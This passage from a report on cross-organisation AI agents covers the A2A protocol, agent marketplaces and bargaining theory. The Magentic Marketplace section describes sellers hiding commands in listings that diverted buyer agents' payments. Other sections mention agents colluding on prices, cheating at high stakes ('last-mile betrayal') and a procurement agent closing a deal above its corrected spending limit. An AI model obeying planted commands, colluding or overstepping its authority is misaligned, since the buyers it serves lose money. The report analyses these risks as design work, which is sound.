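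*Internet of Agents* (2024), a paper from Tsinghua and Peking universities, identifies a different obstacle. It reports that existing frameworks struggle to include third-party agents because they rely on agents defined in their own ecosystems, and that most frameworks run on a single device. These are compatibility problems. Control depends more on who runs an agent than on who wrote it. If the laptop firm downloads an agent that someone else wrote and runs it on its own servers, the firm can still change the agent's prompt and shut it down.

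### Contract Net and open systems

Researchers were already distributing work without a central controller in 1980. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers, or nodes, that shared no memory and assigned tasks by negotiation:

1. A node with a task, called the manager, announces it. The announcement briefly describes the task and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and the deadline.
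2. Other nodes compare the announcements they receive and bid on tasks that suit them.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The winner does the task or divides it, announces the parts and becomes a manager itself.

In Smith's example, the network tracks vehicles over a large area. Managers have processing power but no sensors, so they look for a group of sensor nodes that covers their area well. The sensor nodes prefer the nearest manager because communication with it is more reliable. A contract forms only if both sides agree, so a manager cannot call a node that has not bid.

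Contract Net resembles a market between companies more than CrewAI or MetaGPT does, but no node benefits from misleading another. A sensor node reports its true position because it works for the same system as the manager. In Smith's simulation of the example, the user supplies the procedures that nodes use to rank tasks and bids. A node that lacks the procedures for a type of task can request them and run them. That is convenient among one owner's computers, but a company would be reckless to let a customer's agent install code this way. Contract Net therefore belongs beside AgentNet in the table, as a system of peers under one owner.

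In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith (1981) included a shared aim in their definition of distributed problem solving, the "cooperative solution of problems" by a decentralised group of problem solvers. Wooldridge (2026) writes in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field began with this cooperative picture and later broadened to include every kind of interaction between AI systems.

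Separate ownership was central to another line of work from the same period. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong expected computer applications to depend on communication between subsystems that people had developed independently, for reasons that included competition, different goals and responsibilities, economics and geography. Competition gives owners a reason to hide information, but geography alone does not. The two difficulties therefore have partly different causes, and a network can have one without the other.

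In *Offices are Open Systems*, Hewitt applied the idea to work inside an organisation, which complicates the notion of a single owner. In a large company, the purchasing department may be unable to change an agent that the finance department runs, and the two departments may want different things. Unlike separate companies, they have a common superior who can order a change. Until that person does so, a developer in purchasing faces a smaller version of the problem that exists between companies.

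*Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed an early alternative to an owner's commands, in which trade and prices could combine the local decisions of different parties into useful behaviour across a large computing system. A price gives another party's agent a reason to do a task, so the buyer doesn't need the power to make it run.

These ideas did not lead to a working web of agents at the time. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, describe how FIPA, an ambitious set of standards, failed to reach the scale of the open web. They conclude that this was mainly because the agents couldn't reason generally enough to make the standards worth adopting. Wooldridge and colleagues blame the difficulty of telling an agent what one wants, poor language abilities, weak computers and tools that did not suit developers.

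None of these explanations is the lack of a common owner, so this history doesn't support the strong claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the earlier networks never grew large enough to show whether an orchestrator could direct agents owned by others. Language models have since removed several of the old obstacles, so ownership matters more now.

### The laptop purchase with sellers' own agents

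Suppose the firm keeps its researcher, analyst, reviewer and orchestrator, but now buys from one of three sellers that each run a sales agent. The researcher asks all three for a quote on 200 laptops.

The researcher agent adds a standing instruction from its own prompt, where its developer told it to write "not found" instead of guessing. The sales agent receives this as a line in a customer's message, and the seller's role prompt may tell it to sound certain about delivery dates. The researcher's firm can't see that prompt or set the sales agent's tools, one of which might allow a discount of up to 8% if a customer threatens to leave.

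The orchestrator can't make the sellers' agents answer its request. The first seller's agent replies within a minute. The second replies the next morning, after an employee has approved its quote, and the third never replies. A deadline, as in Contract Net, lets the firm go ahead with the quotes it has, at the risk of missing the best one. A seller's agent can also write out of turn, for instance to offer a lower price after the analyst has started comparing quotes, so the firm has to decide in advance whether late offers count.

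When a firm's agents deal with a seller's agent, their only shared memory is what they send each other. The firm can require a form with the price, warranty, delivery date and number in stock, and use a program to return any form with an empty field. But if the seller's agent enters "200 in stock", the firm can't check the figure in the seller's database. If the firm's own research agent had reported the figure, the firm could open that agent's trace and find the page it came from.

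If only 140 laptops arrive, the firm won't know whether the sales agent invented the figure, read an old record or promised the same laptops to two customers. Reid and colleagues use the term "attribution" for finding out who or what caused an outcome, and it is one of four governance practices they expect to come under strain when agents interact. But if the contract makes the seller responsible for delivery, the firm can demand the missing laptops without knowing what went wrong inside the seller's system.

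Evaluation, which means finding out whether agents are fit for their purpose, is another of the four. The firm can test its reviewer by planting errors in 100 drafts. To test a seller's agent as thoroughly, it would have to send 100 sham enquiries, which the seller might well block. The seller could also switch to another model the next day, and the results would then be weak evidence about the agent that handles the real order.

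The firm can halt its own agents at any point, but once it has accepted a quote, halting them doesn't cancel the purchase. It has to send a cancellation, and the effect depends on the terms of sale. If the orchestrator crashes after placing the order, the firm still owes the money.

The firm keeps every control on its own side of the purchase. It decides what to disclose, which quotes to consider and whether to pay. Its code still blocks any order above $200,000, because the check acts on the firm's order and not on the seller's agent. The firm can therefore still control most of the purchase from the centre, even though it no longer controls all the agents.

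### Contractors a firm does not own

Contracting is a serious objection to the strong claim that central control requires common ownership. Businesses directed outsiders long before they had LLM agents. A construction company coordinates a whole building site without owning the electrician who works there. It can give the electrician a specification and a deadline, demand progress reports, inspect the work and end the contract. These powers correspond roughly to an orchestrator's ability to write instructions, schedule work, read state and halt agents.

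The example of a company hiring an electrician leaves the weak argument intact, because the electrician can refuse the job, arrive late or ignore the specification. The company can then withhold payment, hire someone else or go to court. An owner has tighter control over its agents than an employer has over its staff, let alone contractors, because it can block an agent's access to a document, as Waites did with the Critic, instead of relying on the agent to obey. A framework developer who deals with outside agents loses that extra control and has to rely on the same remedies as other businesses.

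Whether that is good enough depends partly on how well the usual remedies suit agents. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than people can intervene, that their identities are short-lived, and that dismissal and legal liability do not deter them. Liability can still deter the company behind an agent, if the firm knows which company that is. The firm will find out and insist on a contract for a $190,000 order. It won't go to court over an answer that cost a few cents, so it needs a cheaper safeguard for small transactions between strangers' agents.

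The contractor comparison therefore shows that central control does not always require common ownership. One organisation can direct work in another, at least where the parties can identify each other and the stakes justify the cost of a contract. In other cases, central control depends on how far platforms and protocols can substitute for a contract.

### Whether many systems cross the line

La Malfa and colleagues record another objection, that most practical uses don't require an open environment and central orchestration is enough. If so, the weak argument is correct but rarely matters. Reid and colleagues found few deliberately connected agents in mid-2026, which supports this view. By contrast, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, a November 2026 survey, holds that deployment increasingly depends on agents working together across organisations. Both could be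 right, since the survey describes a trend, but only Reid and colleagues base their view on consultations with companies.

A firm can also leave the singular setting without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with systems a company has built to deal with a human customer or supplier. Suppose a shop owns and runs three support agents, and a customer uses an AI browser, or an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, to ask for a refund. The shop's software hasn't changed, and its orchestrator still directs the same three agents. But the conversation now includes a fourth agent that the shop can't switch off and whose instructions it can't see.

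The shop may have relied on an unwritten assumption that the customer is human. A person gives up after a few refusals, but an agent could try 500 wordings of the same request overnight. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' services. Consumers can adopt these agents quickly because they don't need approval from a risk department.

This makes the weak argument apply more widely, because a developer can't tell whether it applies from the team's list of agents alone. The seller in the laptop purchase has the same problem. If it built its sales chat for human buyers, the firm's researcher is the outside agent, and the seller may not know it is there.

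## Connecting agents from different organisations through protocols

The laptop firm's researcher and a seller's sales agent may run on different software, so they need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

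The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, whereas A2A lets one agent delegate a task to another. A seller could use MCP to let the researcher search its price list. If they used A2A instead, the researcher would ask the sales agent for a quote, and the sales agent would decide how to produce it.

### A request for a quote

The format of every message is set out in the A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields and states. Suppose the firm's researcher wants a quote from a seller that supports version 1.0. It starts with the seller's agent card, a machine-readable file that describes the sales agent. An abridged card might look like this:

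```
name: Laptop Sales Agent
description: Quotes prices and delivery dates for business laptops
provider: (the seller's name and website)
version: 1.0.0
supportedInterfaces: (where and how to send messages)
capabilities: streaming, pushNotifications
securitySchemes: OAuth 2.0
skills:
    id: bulk-quote
    description: Quotes for orders of ten or more laptops
    examples: "Quote for 50 laptops delivered to Leeds"
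```

The researcher can fetch the card from a fixed path on the seller's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, but it has to find the seller first. A2A has no standard registry of agents, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, which the Agentic AI Foundation published in September. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists work on registries among future plans.

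The seller writes the card, and the format doesn't require the `provider` field, so a valid card can leave out which organisation runs the agent. The seller can sign the card cryptographically, which lets the researcher check that nobody has altered it and that it comes from the named provider. The signature doesn't show whether the seller will deliver on time.

The `securitySchemes` field lists the ways the researcher can prove its identity, such as an API key (a secret code for access to a service) or OAuth 2.0 (a common way of granting software limited access to an account). The researcher has to get its credentials outside A2A, so two companies that have never dealt with each other may still need people to make the first connection. For example, someone at the firm may have to open a business account with the seller.

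Once it has credentials, the researcher calls an operation named `SendMessage`:

```
message:
    messageId: msg-1
    parts: "Please quote for 200 office laptops."
configuration:
    returnImmediately: true
```

The sales agent can answer a simple question directly. For a quote, it creates a task and returns the task's `id` and `status`, and usually a `contextId`, which groups related tasks and messages. Without the `returnImmediately` setting, the researcher's call would wait until the task ended or paused. Ghumare suspects this default is the cause when developers complain of timeouts.

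Version 1.0 has nine task states, one of which only marks an unknown status. The names of the others, without the prefix `TASK_STATE_`, are:

| State | Meaning for the quote | Is the task over? |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The sales agent has acknowledged the request | No |
| `WORKING` | It is preparing the quote | No |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | It needs more information from the researcher | No, paused |
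| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | It needs a credential or someone's approval | No, paused |
| `COMPLETED` | It has finished successfully | Yes |
| `FAILED` | It has stopped because of an error | Yes |
| `CANCELED` | The task ended before completion | Yes |
| `REJECTED` | It has decided not to do the task | Yes |

Suppose the task changes from `WORKING` to `INPUT_REQUIRED`, and the sales agent asks for the delivery address in the status message. The researcher sends the address in a new message with the same `taskId`, and the sales agent continues. A2A gives the sales agent a standard way to stop and ask, as the booking agent did about its missing airport, but can't prevent it from guessing the address instead.

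The quote may then have to wait for an employee's approval. The researcher can check the task's status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the seller's system can send a notice. If approval takes 18 hours, checking every ten minutes means 108 requests, so a notice is more practical. But the seller's system may stop trying to deliver notices after repeated failures, so the researcher should check the status itself before its deadline.

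The finished quote arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output:

```
status: TASK_STATE_COMPLETED
artifacts:
    name: Quote
    parts:
        unit_price: 940
        quantity: 200
        in_stock: 200
```

A2A defines the artifact and its parts, but not the fields for price and stock, so the two companies need a separate agreement about what a quote contains. For purchases, the Agentic AI Foundation describes two other protocols that work with A2A. The Universal Commerce Protocol defines the checkout data, and the Agentic Payment Protocol adds proof that the buyer authorised the payment.

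The sales agent itself reports the `COMPLETED` state, as AutoGen's assistant does with "TERMINATE". The firm can check that $940 × 200 is $188,000, which is below its ceiling, but A2A gives the firm no new way to verify the stock figure.

If the sales agent needs approval before reserving the stock, it can switch the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The researcher may have no authority to approve the reservation. If the researcher is working on an A2A task for the firm's orchestrator, it can switch that task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` too, passing the request up until it reaches a person. The specification recommends sending any credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in the chain could read credentials sent back in messages.

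### What the buyer can still control

A framework gives its developer four powers over each agent. A2A replaces them with requests:

| Power in a framework | What the buyer can do through A2A | What the seller still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Write the agent's instructions | Describe the task and list acceptable output formats | The role prompt, tools and limits, and whether to accept the task |
| Call the agent | Send a message, then wait or ask for updates | When the work starts and how long it takes |
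| Read and change its state | Read the task's status, results and some of its history | Its memory and reasoning, and which messages it stores |
| Halt the agent | Ask to cancel the task | Whether it can or will cancel |

Most of these limits are intentional. A2A is designed to let agents work together without access to each other's "internal state, memory, or tools", the only arrangement many companies would accept.

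The seller largely controls even the shared record of a task, because its agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history and can return fewer than the researcher requests. The firm should therefore store its own copy of every message, labelled with the `taskId`. These copies would show what the sales agent promised, but not how it arrived at the promise.

Cancellation is also weaker than an owner's power to stop an agent. The specification says that success "is not guaranteed", since the task may already have ended or reached a stage that the seller can't cancel. The `CANCELED` state also doesn't show that the seller has undone anything. If the sales agent had asked the warehouse to hold 200 laptops, the firm would need separate confirmation that the warehouse had released them.

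The seller also sets more of the terms. Its card can require callers to support an extension to the basic protocol, and its agent must refuse any caller that doesn't. The researcher can also request an extension, such as one that attaches evidence to every stock figure. But if the sales agent doesn't support the requested version, it should normally ignore the request and continue. The firm must then accept the answer without the evidence or go to another seller.

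In *AWCP* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers object that messages leave an outside agent with too little of the material it needs. Suppose a company wants another firm's agent to check its software for security flaws. A2A can send selected files as attachments, but Nie and colleagues argue that these arrive without the project's version history and testing tools. Their protocol lends the outside agent a workspace instead:

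1. The company's agent proposes a task and a time limit, and the outside agent accepts or declines.
2. The company's agent sends credentials for a chosen folder.
3. The outside agent works on the files with its own tools and reports its progress.
4. It returns the results, which the company can apply automatically or review first, and both sides close the connection.

This restores some of the shared context that a framework provides. The company can also cancel the loan or let it expire, which is a firmer way to stop further access than asking another agent to stop working. However, the loan shares only the company's own files, and the company can't recall information that the outside agent has already copied. Nie and colleagues used the protocol to prepare a dataset and stamp compliance documents. This shows that lending a workspace is feasible, but not that it produces better results than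 exchanging messages.

### A2A in production at Eon

Eon, a cloud data company, uses A2A in an assistant called Buzz, which answers questions using a customer's cloud inventory, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes the project in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026). A root agent picks a specialist, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside one service, so an ordinary function call is enough to reach them.

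Three other agents had to run elsewhere. One holds live-system credentials that Buzz should not have. Another maintains a company's data definitions and gets updates on its own schedule. The third could be any agent a customer has built on a framework Eon doesn't run, with code Eon will never see. Eon could have written its own connection for each of the first two, but connecting to a customer's agent required a protocol that both sides already knew.

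Agent cards made it easy to add agents. A customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Buzz turns the card into a tool description for its routing model, so the card's wording affects when Buzz calls the agent. An outside developer can therefore influence Eon's orchestrator without access to it. For example, a laptop seller could describe its agent as the best source for every kind of computer and attract requests the agent can't handle well. Eon added a switch that stops Buzz from choosing an agent automatically but still lets users call it by name.

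A2A can authenticate the calling system, but one gap is that it has no standard field for the person asking the question. The correct answer can depend on who that person is, since a company's sales and finance teams, for example, may define "active customer" differently. Without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as though the question came from a general service account.

Eon put the user's identity in `context_id`, the field that groups related messages, and programmed the remote agent to extract it and read the data with that user's permissions. Schifter warns other developers that this works because Eon owns both agents. Under version 1.0, callers should not invent a context identifier unless they know how the other side will process it. The laptop seller would have no reason to look for an employee's name there, or to treat it as proof that the employee may spend $188,000.

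Eon considered it a bigger problem that answers can lack provenance, a record of where they came from. An agent might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but a colleague who sees only this sentence can't check the figure. Eon wrote an extension to carry the supporting information, but other companies' software can't read it unless their developers add that ability. A provenance field would still be of limited help to the laptop firm, because the seller would fill it in. The warehouse record and time attached to the seller's stock figure could both be wrong.

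Three more faults then appeared in production, and these were the first to affect users. Schifter concludes that A2A "added failure modes rather than removing them" but would choose it again, because Eon can now update its agents separately and customers can add their own. The account appears on the website of the foundation that hosts A2A, so its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

Eon was still using version 0.3 of A2A, and its account covers mainly its own agents and includes no results from agents that customers supplied. The account is therefore good evidence about using A2A to connect separate systems within a company, but hardly any evidence about cooperation between companies. The identity problem would probably be harder to solve if another company owned one of the agents, because Eon's solution depended on changing both.

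### How widely companies use A2A

A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, also hosts MCP. In *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the A2A project says that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the cloud providers with built-in support.

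Several frameworks, including CrewAI and AG2, also support A2A. *One Agent, Every Channel* (Tom Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced a shared layer in August for connecting an agent to A2A, MCP and the messaging service Telegram. This gave Microsoft Agent Framework another way to use A2A. A developer can therefore keep a team centrally directed while giving it access to outside agents.

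But backing a protocol requires little of a company, and a framework can support A2A even if few developers use it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a November explainer (Rijo, 2026), puts use much lower, at 5 of 22 AI firms. That figure comes from an image caption that doesn't list the firms or define use, so it can't support an estimate for industry as a whole.

Published agent cards are a more direct measure. In July, Lumar's *A2A agent card* described them as standard inside companies' agent platforms but "still rare on the open web". In August, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations with a card, but a client following the specification could read the cards of only ten. An outside agent can't use an unreadable card to find out how to make contact.

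A later count on a related site, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers with a card, 258 of which conform to version 1.0.0. That makes 61% of the cards usable, compared with 15% in August. The sixfold rise in the number of cards in such a short time may be due as much to a wider search as to new adoption. Neither count measures how many agents have done work for an outside caller.

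Some companies accept requests from outside clients. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents access for "external A2A clients" under version 0.3 of the protocol. Corti's agent, whose example request is for the medical code for asthma, supports only version 1.0. A client that supports only 0.3 could therefore use Vectara's service but not Corti's.

According to its documentation, Corti also departs from the A2A specification by assuming version 1.0 when a caller doesn't state its version. The specification requires agents to assume 0.3. So two companies that both support A2A can still need their developers to sort out a connection.

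Evidence of exchanges between named companies is much harder to find. In its announcement, the A2A project reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but it does not name any two companies whose agents have completed a task together. Online advertising is a plausible place for such exchanges, since buyers and sellers of advertising space already trade through software. Rijo reports that the trade body IAB Tech Lab has built reference agents for this market, but they rely mainly on MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

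Companies may be using A2A with one another without publishing the details, but the public record fits what Reid and colleagues heard from industry. A2A has wide institutional support, but there is little public evidence of how well it works between agents with different owners.

### Internet of Agents

*Internet of Agents*, the paper that criticised frameworks for excluding third-party agents, offers an experimental alternative. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2025. Its system has a central server that keeps a registry of agents, sets up group chats and delivers messages. Each agent connects through a small program that translates between the agent and the server. The agents form a team as follows:

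1. An agent with a task searches the registry for agents with suitable skills.
2. It opens a group chat with the ones it selects.
3. The agents discuss the task, assign parts of it, wait for results when necessary and agree on a conclusion. Language models choose when to move between these phases and who speaks next.
4. An agent that needs help with its part can search the registry again and form a smaller team.

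The researchers used the system to connect AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, two agents built independently by other developers. On open-ended tasks, the pair won 66% to 76% of comparisons with either agent working alone. A team of simple agents also outperformed earlier systems on the GAIA benchmark. Some of the gain over a single agent may come from the extra computing that a second agent brings.

The experiment shows that agents with different designs can find each other and share work without a developer assigning every role. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter had different developers, but the researchers ran both agents and the server. *Internet of Agents* therefore tests whether different agents can work together but, like the AgentNet study, does not test this with agents owned by different organisations.

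Its server would become more important if companies connected their own agents. Whoever ran it could decide which sellers appeared in the laptop researcher's search and which messages got through, even without controlling the sellers' prompts or memories.

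## Platforms and agreements in place of a common owner

A2A lets the laptop firm's researcher ask a seller for a quote, but it provides no way to make the seller keep its word. Companies can fill part of this gap by accepting common rules, as in the federated setting that Reid and colleagues describe. Sometimes the participants write the rules together. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. In other cases, one party sets the terms and everyone who wants to trade has to accept them, as retailers do when their pricing software competes on Amazon.

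### Who can apply which control

Suppose the firm and its three sellers join a marketplace for office equipment. Each company still runs its own agents. The agreement binds the companies, and the marketplace's software carries their messages and payments. Most of the controls below come from Reid and colleagues, who assign each one to the party that can apply it.

| Control | In the laptop purchase | Where it comes from |
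|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | Sellers accept the terms and enter their agents in joint tests | The agreement |
| Identity | The operator links every agent to a company that others can verify | Marketplace software |
| Message format | The software rejects a quote that lacks a price, quantity or delivery date | Marketplace software |
| Logging | Each company signs a record of what its agents did | Marketplace software |
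| Spending limit | A person at the firm approves any order above a set sum | The firm |
| Suspension | The operator pauses agents whose prices move in a suspicious pattern | Marketplace software |
| Disputes | The terms name an arbitrator, the evidence that counts and a period for cancelling | The agreement |

The controls in the software come closest to the control an owner would have. If the marketplace blocks incomplete quotes, the seller gains nothing by ignoring the rule, just as Waites's Critic could not open a document without a function for opening it. But the seller can break a term in the agreement, and the firm then has to go to the arbitrator.

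Companies whose agents share a fixed format also need to agree on what its terms mean. One company may use "in stock" for laptops in its own warehouse and another for laptops it can order from the manufacturer. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to define such terms, and both agents to send a structured statement of the deal before either commits. The format can also separate offers from other messages. In the research bargaining simulator from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), agents use one tool to make a binding offer and another to send a message, so a program never has to guess whether "we could look at $900" is an offer.

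Spending limits can fail even in a well-run marketplace. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the negotiations take several days. Partway through, somebody notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't reverse the deal on its own, because the seller may already have set stock aside. A second check just before the commitment would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to object. A marketplace that handles payments could go further and refuse any payment above the current limit, even if the agent hasn't checked the limit.

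### What the rules leave open

The firm still can't inspect the sellers' agents. If one of them overstates its seller's stock, the signed log helps the firm win in arbitration, but the firm can't discover the false figure before it orders.

Shared rules also don't give the companies shared aims. An agent can deal honestly until the stakes are high and then cheat, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. A reputation score offers little protection, because the seller's score is highest just before the big order. Holding the firm's $188,000 until the laptops arrive would work better, because it doesn't rely on the seller's past behaviour.

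Collusion is harder to deal with, because the companies whose agents collude profit from it. Without communicating, sellers' agents may each learn that rivals match every price cut, and stop cutting prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms (not language models). An operator can look for prices that rise together, which no single participant is in a position to do. But prices can also rise together without collusion, for example when memory chips get more expensive. An operator that takes a percentage of every sale also has a weak incentive to investigate.

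All these controls also work only inside the marketplace. If a seller's agent persuades the researcher to continue on another messaging service, the firm loses the log, the format checks and perhaps the arbitrator. The firm has to prevent this itself by letting its agent connect only to approved services.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' assistant agents and businesses' service agents traded through one operator. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. All the customers and businesses were invented.

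Every agent goes through a central server:

1. It registers with a name and description and receives an access key.
2. It asks the server which actions are available.
3. It acts. A customer's agent can search, send messages and pay, while a business's agent can send messages and order proposals. Both can collect their incoming messages.

The operator controls the register, search results, message delivery and payments, while the models decide whom to contact, what to offer and what to buy.

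A typical customer wants a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22, so a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If the customer requires live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases, and the optimum is the sum if every customer bought from the cheapest suitable business.

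Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as small open-weight models. When the server gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. Every model did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the leading companies' models still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

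In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business answered first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed in all models, though GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). They also conclude that better offers would lose if they came late. The acceptance rates alone can't establish that, since a buyer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the others are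 no better, but an agent that doesn't wait can't know whether a later offer would be better.

With such an agent, the laptop firm would probably buy from the seller whose agent replies within a minute, and never read the quote that arrives the next morning. The operator could remove the advantage of replying quickly by holding all quotes until a deadline and releasing them together. It should also shuffle them, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers are strongly biased towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, counts a model's choices as evidence about price, quality or brand only after checking that order doesn't determine them.

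An operator can also screen what sellers write. Some businesses in the simulation claimed fake awards, and others hid commands in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. The hidden commands often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two of the small open-weight models.

These are 2025 models, and later ones may wait for a second offer. A more lasting limitation of the simulation as a test of shared rules is that Microsoft ran all the agents. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to the agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, so the results don't show what would happen in the marketplace if a company tried to cheat.

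### Later simulations and a market in real goods

Market rules that work for people may not work as well for agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments with the double auction, in which buyers and sellers all post prices and trade when two prices meet. Markets of language-model agents approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets, or never reached it, and realised less of the possible gains from trade.

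There is still a case for setting rules for agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation between agents with formal procedures for pairing them, and concluded that designed procedures are "indispensable" for preventing market failure. Its markets had only five agents on each side. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) presents a simulator closer to the laptop firm's problem. Before paying, buyers see only the advertised quality, the price, the seller's reputation and any warranty, while sellers know the true quality. Researchers can change one rule and keep the rest of the market the same.

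People have also let agents trade real belongings for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained for a week on the messaging service Slack, without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

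Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In parallel simulated markets, some employees had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, between the same buyer and seller. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A marketplace that relied on complaints would therefore miss this kind of disadvantage.

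The employees were separate principals with their own money and goods, which makes this better evidence than a simulation. But Anthropic had an owner's powers over both sides of every deal, because it wrote the agents' prompts, chose their models and ran the program that gave them turns.

### A limit on bargaining with private information

Even with faultless agents and rules that everybody obeyed, two owners would miss some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller of a single item, under the following conditions:

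- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's figure.
- The two figures are independent, their ranges overlap, and any figure within a range is possible.
- Each side cares only about its own expected gain, and will misstate its figure if that pays.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side joins if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

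Under these conditions, no rules can produce a trade every time the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The proof covers informal haggling as well as formal auctions. Whatever strategies the two sides settle on, a coordinator could ask each side what the item is worth to them and carry out those strategies for them, with the same result. So it is enough to prove the theorem for rules under which neither side gains by lying.

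Let the buyer's value and the seller's cost each be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If trade happens only when the value exceeds the cost by at least d dollars, the expected gain per pair is:

gain = 100 × (1/6 − x²/2 + x³/3), where x = d / 100

Someone who knew both figures could order a trade whenever there was anything to gain, so d would be 0 and the expected gain would be $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best voluntary, truthful rules without a subsidy require a gap of at least $25. The formula then gives 100 × (1/6 − 1/32 + 1/192), or $14.06.

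| Arrangement | Gap needed for a trade | Pairs that trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures known | None | 50% | $16.67 |
| Best voluntary rules without a subsidy | $25 | 28% | $14.06 |
| A broker seeking the most profit | $50 | 12.5% | $8.33 |

The best rules lose almost half the trades but keep about 84% of the gain, because the lost trades are the ones worth least.

In a simple game that achieves this result, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A seller with a cost of $40 therefore asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values the item at $60 offers $48.33. They miss a trade that would have created $20 of value because each held out for a better price, which was sensible given what it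 knew.

A marketplace could pay the two sides to be honest, but this would cost it at least $16.67 per pair on average, as much as the two sides would gain from trading. If they can trade only through a profit-seeking broker, the broker earns most by blocking every trade that would gain them less than $50 combined. The average gain per pair then falls to $8.33, and the broker keeps half of it. Competing marketplaces would limit this power, but the laptop firm should not assume that an operator wants as many good trades as possible.

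The 84% assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are spread evenly. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rules always capture at least half of the full gain when the two figures are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The loss disappears if everyone knows that the buyer's value is above $950 and the seller's cost is below $940, because a fixed price of $945 then secures every trade. Competition also shrinks the loss towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

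Actual agents also fall short for other reasons. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, and even the strongest left some gains unrealised. The best performer opened with an extreme price and conceded in measured steps, which won it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Cautious buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

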